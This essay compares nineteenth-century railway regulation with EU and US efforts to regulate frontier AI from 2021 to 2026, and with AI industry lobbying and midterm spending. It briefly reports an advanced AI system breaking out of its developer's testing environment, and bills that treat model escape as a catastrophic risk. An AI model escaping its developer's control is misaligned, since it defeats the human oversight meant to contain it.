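| Specialist commission | 1873 | 1887 |
| Binding limits on rates | 1893-94 | 1906 |

Britain regulated railway safety and discrimination long before the United States did, but it regulated rates only about twelve years earlier. Its regulatory lag on rates was 55 years, from the traders' petition of 1839 to the act of 1894. The American lag was 38 years, from the first resolutions in Congress to the Hepburn Act. Britain had neither states nor a supreme court, so a long delay over rates can occur without them.

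The constitutional explanation still partly accounts for the earlier steps. Parliament had created every British railway company and could attach conditions to all of them, whereas Congress faced companies that the states had chartered. This difference probably explains a good part of the 47-year gap between the first British railway law and the Interstate Commerce Act.

British companies also made a constitutional argument, that their private acts were bargains with shareholders which Parliament could not honourably change. Peel accepted part of this in 1844. Opponents of an 1847 bill then used Gladstone's weak act as a reason not to pass a stronger one, saying the bill would break the bargain made in that act. A Great Western director was still making the case in 1870. American railroads had used the same argument with the Supreme Court's support. In Britain no judge could enforce it, but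 it worked because enough MPs believed it or found it useful.

Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the delay, because Morrison and the 1839 committee had described the problem about fifty years before Parliament set binding limits. It did matter in a narrower way, because nobody could apply the 10 per cent test without usable accounts.

Organised interests explain more of the delay. The historian Geoffrey Alderman counted between 106 and 132 railway directors among about 640 MPs from 1868 to 1879. The number was between 65 and 79 in the 1890s, when the binding limits took effect. *Railway Finance in England*, an older study, judged that Parliament had "practically" never passed laws hostile to the companies. But directors never made up more than about a fifth of the House, so they needed other members to vote with them or stay away.

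The coalition explanation helps here. Gladstone complained in 1844 that his bill was "not a question of party", so he could not call on his own side to carry it against an organised opposition. For most of the century, party managers often left railway votes to members' own judgement, which favoured whichever group cared most. The House of Representatives was similar in the 1870s, before regulation became a Democratic cause.

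Safety inspection of the railways faced fewer of these obstacles. It cost the companies little, did not limit what they charged and probably reassured nervous passengers. A concern for safety did not guarantee a quick law, since the nineteenth-century inquiries into factory boilers did not lead to regular state inspection. The difference seems to have been that railway companies had little reason to fight the inspectors.

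### The AI Act, 2021-2026

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that classified AI systems by the risk posed by their uses. It would ban a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and require disclosure for some others. To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote.

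The Commission's scheme suited programs built for one job, but a language model that can draft a contract, write software and screen job applicants fits no single category. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models nearly failed. In June 2023 more than 150 European executives signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. Negotiators settled in December on light duties for all general-purpose models and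 heavier ones for the most powerful.

The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the act entered into force on 1 August. The duties on general-purpose models began a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU had enforceable rules for frontier AI about three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared.

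### What the EU postponed

The rest of the act has moved more slowly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the act's deadlines. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
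| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The two main delays are 16 and 12 months. The omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff who use AI, and moved AI in machinery out of the act's main system and into the EU's machinery law. But it added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent.

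A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling that model without complying with them until it significantly changes the design. The extra 16 months therefore also give companies more time to qualify for this exemption.

The official reason is that companies would have had to comply without knowing how. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, and leaves European standards bodies to turn these requirements into procedures. A company that follows a published standard can presume it has met the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows how late that work ran. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025, and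 published the first standard in October 2026. Many governments were also late in setting up the national authorities to enforce the rules.

The political reason for the changes to the AI Act was competitiveness. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) described the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo, a critic who thinks the act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that the EU had only gained time.

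Companies had also asked for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a postponement in November. The standards bodies had missed their second deadline in between, so it is unclear from the timing whether the Commission was responding to lobbying, a real technical problem or both.

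The rules for general-purpose models are a better test, and they show that missing standards did not make delay unavoidable. The duties on those models began on time, with a voluntary code of practice in place of standards, which the Commission had not even requested by October 2026. But a handful of companies build the most powerful models, while the high-risk rules apply to a great many employers, banks and manufacturers, who would have found it harder to work from a general code. Those businesses are also European, whereas most leading developers are American, so the EU postponed the duties that would have affected its own industry most. Both the technical and the interest-group explanations fit that choice.

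The US Congress set a deadline for couplers only after the industry had agreed on a design, whereas EU legislators set the AI Act's deadlines before the standards were written, when few people knew how to write them.

### Why the EU is an imperfect control

The EU is a union of 27 states with a court that can annul its laws, so it is a poor match for Britain. In some ways its centre is weaker than that of the United States, since it relies on national authorities for much of its enforcement. Delays by those authorities helped cause the postponement, which gives the constitutional explanation some support. But member governments had already accepted the EU's power to set common rules for products sold across the union, and the act rests on that power, so nobody had to settle first whether the EU could regulate AI.

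The other difference is that the EU hosts few of the leading AI developers, so it had less investment and fewer jobs at stake in frontier models and fewer domestic companies to resist the rules. That could explain its speed even if constitutional limits played no part. But having few developers could also slow regulation, because places without an industry often want to attract one, as the Illinois districts still waiting for a railroad did in 1870. France and Germany seem to have reasoned similarly in 2023, when their own developers were small and hoping to grow.

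The EU's record still counts against the claim that divided government necessarily delays a law on frontier AI. It is weaker evidence about whether ignorance delays regulation. Legislators missed general-purpose models in 2021 because the products that made them important did not yet exist, and agreed on rules for them about a year after ChatGPT. They then had to postpone duties that depended on unfinished technical work. That delay came from a lack of knowledge among engineers as much as legislators.

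## Congress and frontier AI, 2023-2026

The European Union has been able to fine developers of frontier models since August 2026. Members of the US Congress began discussing how to regulate these models in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, but Congress had passed no law to do so by early December 2026. Few people disputed that it had the power to regulate them, and senior members of both parties had proposed bills.

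### Private forums and a roadmap, 2023-2024

Strict regulation had support in 2023, even from the industry. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent body to issue them.

Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who then led the Senate, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote laws on it. With one other Democrat and two Republicans, he held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. The guests included the heads of the largest AI companies, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. At the first forum Schumer asked whether government had to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account every guest raised a hand.

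The public could not attend the forums. Merve Hickok of the policy group CAIDP had told a House committee that March that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who objected to the plan at the time, call the private meetings a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Secrecy probably also made the forums less useful as an inquiry. When Shelby Cullom's committee toured the country in 1885 to ask about railroads, its witnesses spoke on the record, and members could use their testimony in debate.

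Schumer's group published a roadmap on 15 May 2024. It urged Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year and left existing committees to write the rules. In December a House task force under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, issued 66 findings and 89 recommendations. That month Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended weeks later.

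### The moratorium vote, 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in November 2024, and Congress turned from how to regulate AI companies to whether to let the states do it. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said soon afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

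In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against removal.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. But the vote does show that supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, could not pass it without offering something in exchange. President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order in December 2025, and members of Congress began to pair preemption with federal safety rules.

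### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risk, and to hire a licensed outside auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation, to check it.

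Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in immediate danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have issued the licences, with a budget of $100 million a year. Federal and state attorneys general could have sought fines of up to $1 million a day.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the ban would have covered frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the ban turned a minimum standard for state laws into a federal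 maximum.

Conservatives objected too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". Many companies wanted it because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state.

Critics also found technical faults. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a test based on revenue would miss Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with more than $3 billion in funding and no sales. It also noted that a fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, only about 1.2 per cent of revenue for a company taking in $30 billion.

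### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. That week an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the episode in a statement that Rep. Trahan's office published, and said such an incident should not stay behind closed doors.

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes three tiers of developer. The lowest covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, these thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. The thresholds apply to revenue and spending over the previous three years.

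| Tier | Duties under the July bill |
|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly independent audit, and register with the government |
| Very large | Also retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The spending test partly fixed the fault in the June draft. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have escaped the heavier duties under the June draft but not the July version. A laboratory with no revenue would still escape them, however much it spent. The sponsors also shortened the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, as another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, noted.

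The bill's strongest power allowed the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model would contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage. It counted only certain kinds of incident, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

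A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and either could be renewed only on new evidence. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day. Over a year, that would be about 12 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion.

The Interstate Commerce Commission's early orders had no force until a court backed them, and Congress took 19 years to change that. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would have bound companies immediately. But if the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have had to justify the order there, and the bill would have left federal officials no other way to restrict a model on these grounds.

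Other parts of the bill repeated old mistakes. The verifier would have been a contractor of the company it was checking, as steamboat inspectors were under the act of 1838, although licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would have limited the danger. The official in charge, a new under secretary for AI security, could raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would cover fewer of them, just as the fixed charter rates of the 1850s became useless when railroad costs fell. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the under secretary's job in a single line among the definitions. The summary mentions no budget for it, whereas the June draft offered $100 million a year.

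The July bill would have preempted state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but apparently not for a shorter time. It would have barred states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the summary gives no end date for that ban. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. A release archived by Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing. Purser had worried about the June draft but praised the narrower preemption in July.

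The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it there in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had passed committees by 17 September and that none had reached the House floor.

### The Senate's draft

Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was working on a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision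 in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. By mid-September they had also not settled how much power the government would have to block a release, and nobody had published a text. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

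Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, and it leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

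### The midterms and three new bills

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines worries about dangerous models and electricity costs, so it is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

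AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, published a letter to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, saying that the Senate was acting too slowly and proposing a Select Committee on AI with the resources to keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

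Also on 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. In early December they published a draft text, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

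The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, quotes her calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, and most of the other rules after 18 months.

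| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would enforce it | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety framework, licensed auditor, incident reports | CAISI, federal and state attorneys general | No state rules on model development for three years | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The same duties by size of developer, plus emergency orders | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | No state rules on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | In House committee |
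| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Duty of care | Government, with power to block releases | Overrides them | No public text by mid-September |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Stronger laws stand | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, November-December | Government testing, safety standards and liability | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Stronger laws stand | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
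| MONITOR Act, December | Approval before a model's release | Commerce Department | Stronger laws stand | In the Senate, with no Republican sponsor |

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire and need to be reintroduced. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so companies may face one of the FRONTIER Act's main duties before Congress votes on the bill.

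### How much did lawmakers understand?

Congress's own technical advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, wrote about 750 reports between 1972 and 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. Members have since relied on other congressional agencies, committee staff and outsiders who come to see them, including companies. The loss matters, but it does not explain well why Congress has been slow on frontier AI in particular, because Congress was equally short of advisers when it passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. In January 2026 the Senate also passed a bill letting victims of explicit deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

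The forums ended in 2023 and the House task force reported in 2024, but the next important AI provision to reach the floor was the moratorium on state laws, which came from neither inquiry. The inquiries had removed Congress's ignorance and no law followed from them, so ignorance was probably not the obstacle.

The members who know most about AI also disagree. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in his seventies, went back to university to study machine learning. Obernolte helped to lead a main House bill that overrode state frontier laws, while Beyer helped to lead another that protects them. More training for their colleagues would not have settled this disagreement, which is about who should govern AI rather than how models work.

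The best experimental evidence comes from the states. Before ChatGPT was released, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI, expert information or, as a control, a plain message about the think tank. They then measured whether legislators followed links to policy material or signed up for a webinar.

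*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that emailing legislators either stories or expert information raised engagement by roughly 30 per cent over a plain message. Legislators were evidently willing to learn, but expert information engaged them only about as much as stories did, even on a technical subject. The experiment is a limited test of the knowledge explanation, because clicking a link does not show that a legislator understood the problem, and nobody knows whether the emails changed a vote.

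*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, yet most supported government oversight, and Republican support grew after ChatGPT's release. The respondents were not members of Congress, but their answers are evidence against the assumption that uninformed politicians will wait to regulate.

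Knowledge did improve the bills. Over seven weeks in June and July 2026, outside critics persuaded Obernolte and Trahan to change the revenue test, and the sponsors also shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and narrowed the preemption clause. The basic design changed less. The MONITOR Act of December 2026 combines the licences that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 with the Commerce Department office that Romney's group proposed in 2024.

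### What only the companies know

Legislators need some facts that no adviser can supply, because only the companies have them. One is how much of its own research a laboratory has automated, which affects how fast its models will improve.

This is an information gap in the strict sense, since a doctorate in machine learning would not tell a member of Congress the answer. The railroads kept their contracts and accounts from Congress in a similar way, but AI companies can have better reasons for secrecy, because publishing the details of a model's security could help someone steal it. Publishing a rebate contract would have harmed only the parties to it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let developers redact their public reports to protect cybersecurity, public safety, national security and trade secrets. These reasons can justify withholding facts from the public, but not from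 a regulator bound to secrecy.

Carson's group, ARI, has proposed such an arrangement, under which developers would tell the government in confidence how far they had automated their own research, every quarter and whenever something important changed. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have had similar access, but only at the largest companies. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would see the most.

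Legislators were still able to write bills despite these problems. The 2026 bills would make AI companies supply the missing facts, as Cullom's committee proposed to do with the railroads in 1886. A lack of information is a weaker reason for senators to delay a bill that would provide it.

### Preemption and votes

The clause on state law changed more than any other part of the proposals. In 2025 the House voted to suspend nearly all state AI laws for ten years. By June 2026 the sponsors of the leading House draft wanted to suspend only state laws on developing models, for three years, and by July they wanted to suspend only three kinds of frontier AI rules. The December bills leave stronger state laws in force. Most of the 2026 bills included duties to publish frameworks, accept outside checks and report incidents, although their strictness varied.

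Preemption also affected who would sponsor a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. After Trahan dropped the provision overriding stronger state laws, no Republican had formally signed on to the new version, though she was still talking to Obernolte. The elections may also explain this, since Democrats will soon need fewer Republican votes. But Maloy, a Utah Republican, joined the SAFE AI Act and praised it for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. Republicans evidently have no single position on preemption.

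The coalition explanation would predict that division for a law that has not yet passed. Cruz and Trump's officials wanted to restrain the states, while Roy and Blackburn resisted. As in the 1870s, when members of both parties voted on both sides of railroad bills, neither party could supply a reliable majority. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described the earlier attempts as tripping over "one political obstacle or another". There is less evidence than for the railroads, because the only clear recorded vote in the Senate was 99 to 1, which is too lopsided to show a dividing line.

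The midterms may lead Democrats to adopt AI regulation as a party cause. Hickenlooper's letter described the proposed committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", and both Van Hollen and Schumer have reason to promise action. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. A 2027 bill will therefore probably need support from some of the Republicans who wanted preemption, or from enough of those who opposed it.

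Constitutional limits only loosely explain Congress's delay in regulating frontier AI, since no court has narrowed its authority over the field. But because the states can also legislate, companies could gain from a federal law that preempts state laws, and opponents of preemption could lose. Members can disagree about preemption indefinitely while agreeing on audits, much as John Reagan's House and Shelby Cullom's Senate agreed to regulate railroads but spent two years unable to settle how.

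The federal bills stalled mainly over preemption of state law, control of testing and scarce floor time. A lack of technical understanding did not stop members from writing workable bills, and legislators in California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier laws using the same public evidence. It better explains weak details, such as thresholds that can only rise. Companies wanted preemption and helped keep it in the bills, while campaigners on the left and right fought it and helped get it removed.

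## Industry money and lobbying over AI rules, 2023-2026

Some of the AI companies' efforts to influence the federal bills are on public record, because American lobbyists have to report what they earn and which subjects they work on, and political committees have to report what they spend on candidates. By contrast, historians of railroad lobbying have had to rely mostly on letters and testimony.

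### The growth of lobbying

The number of companies, trade associations and other organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026). The number of lobbyists working on AI rose from 1,332 to 3,570, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring.

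These counts overstate the effort that went into frontier AI. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the filings for AI, self-driving vehicles and data centres, and counted anyone who mentioned one of them even once in a year. Software companies hired less than a third of the corporate lobbyists. Hospitals, electricity companies and Netflix lobbied on AI too. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that more than 100 organisations hired their first AI lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, and that some only wanted to sell AI tools to the government.

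Spending on AI lobbying is hard to measure. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a reported record of $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total leaves out companies' own staff and unregistered advisers, but includes the whole fee when a client paid for work on several subjects. Oprysko reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent in a year. The two sources' figures cannot be treated as one series, because 36 per cent growth implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the reported record at the end of that year.

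OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Early in 2026, six companies, including these four, had 307 lobbyists between them, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, April 2026).

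### What the companies asked for

Lobbying reports list the subjects lobbied on but usually not the client's position. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The entry for safety standards would look much the same whether the company wanted stricter standards, weaker ones or none.

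Federal preemption of state AI rules was the dominant lobbying subject in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). The moratorium on state laws came with no federal safety law, so a company that backed it was in effect asking for almost no AI-specific rules. Other companies and investors wanted one light national law to replace the states' laws. A count of filings on preemption alone combines these two groups, though their aims differed.

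Companies can also avoid binding rules by making voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump. That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The accord may have made the bills easier to block, but the timing alone does not show that the companies asked the senators to block them.

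### Two rival networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit group that keeps its own donors secret.

Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI networks, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm with large AI investments, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run the network, is also a spokesman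 for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network (Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*).

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, which "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network's super PACs.

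Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not pay for election work (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The condition may not have kept much money out of elections, because a non-profit can spend a restricted gift on its other work and use other donors' money for campaigns. In the second quarter, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to a super PAC that was spending heavily in a New York primary (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

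Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that the AI industry gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for. The total includes money from both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's, which the two sides partly spent campaigning against each other.

### The Bores race

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-written the state's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in the 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him. The Public First network spent between $12 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count, and other groups brought the total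 on his side to about $19 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote and then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, according to Fortune (June 2026). Leading the Future had helped to defeat one critic, but another won the seat, and Public First lost despite far outspending its rival. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate. Nathan Calvin of the pro-regulation group Encode AI took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin supported the other side, but Lasher's margin and his position on AI make this reading plausible.

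The networks did well in other races. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, 25 of the first 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported won their primaries, one lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's.

### The general election

Crypto and AI groups together spent about $250 million on the midterms. Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reported on 4 November that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. White's later count, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), showed that the crypto network had lost another race, in Michigan's 4th district, by 13 November.

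White attributes $170 million of this money to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI groups, close to the $79 million that Stan reports across 68 House and Senate seats. In White's list, three of the nine defeats (the Senate races in Ohio and Texas, and Wisconsin's 1st district) involved only crypto money, including $64 million in Ohio. AI groups spent about $7 million on the losing side in the other six.

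| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result for the AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1m for the Republican | None listed | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1m for the Republican | $810,000 on the same side | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Over $200,000 on the same side | Lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | None listed | Lost |
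| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | $700,000 on the same side | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | None listed | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for the Republican in her primary, then $612,000 against her | None listed | AI groups on both sides |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | $13.9m on the same side | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against the Republican, $977,000 for the Democrat in his primary | None listed | Won |

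The table includes AI groups with opposite aims. The money in Alabama and the spending against the Republican in Colorado came from Public First. Leading the Future's one large loss was in South Carolina, where Stan's figure of $4.8 million is higher than White's. The Republican there, Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Both networks had become cautious by then. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and a campaign-finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

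### Why spending is weak evidence of influence

A network that mostly supports safe candidates will win most of its races whether or not its money has any effect. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If it had chosen sides in those 18 by tossing a coin, it could have expected to win 83 of the 92 races, or 90 per cent, compared with the 91 per cent it actually won. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future's 25 primary winners, because the total does not show how many of them needed help.

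Donating to a candidate who is sure to win may still make sense. White thinks such donations buy or reward loyalty. If so, their influence would show up in how members later treat the industry's bills, not in election results.

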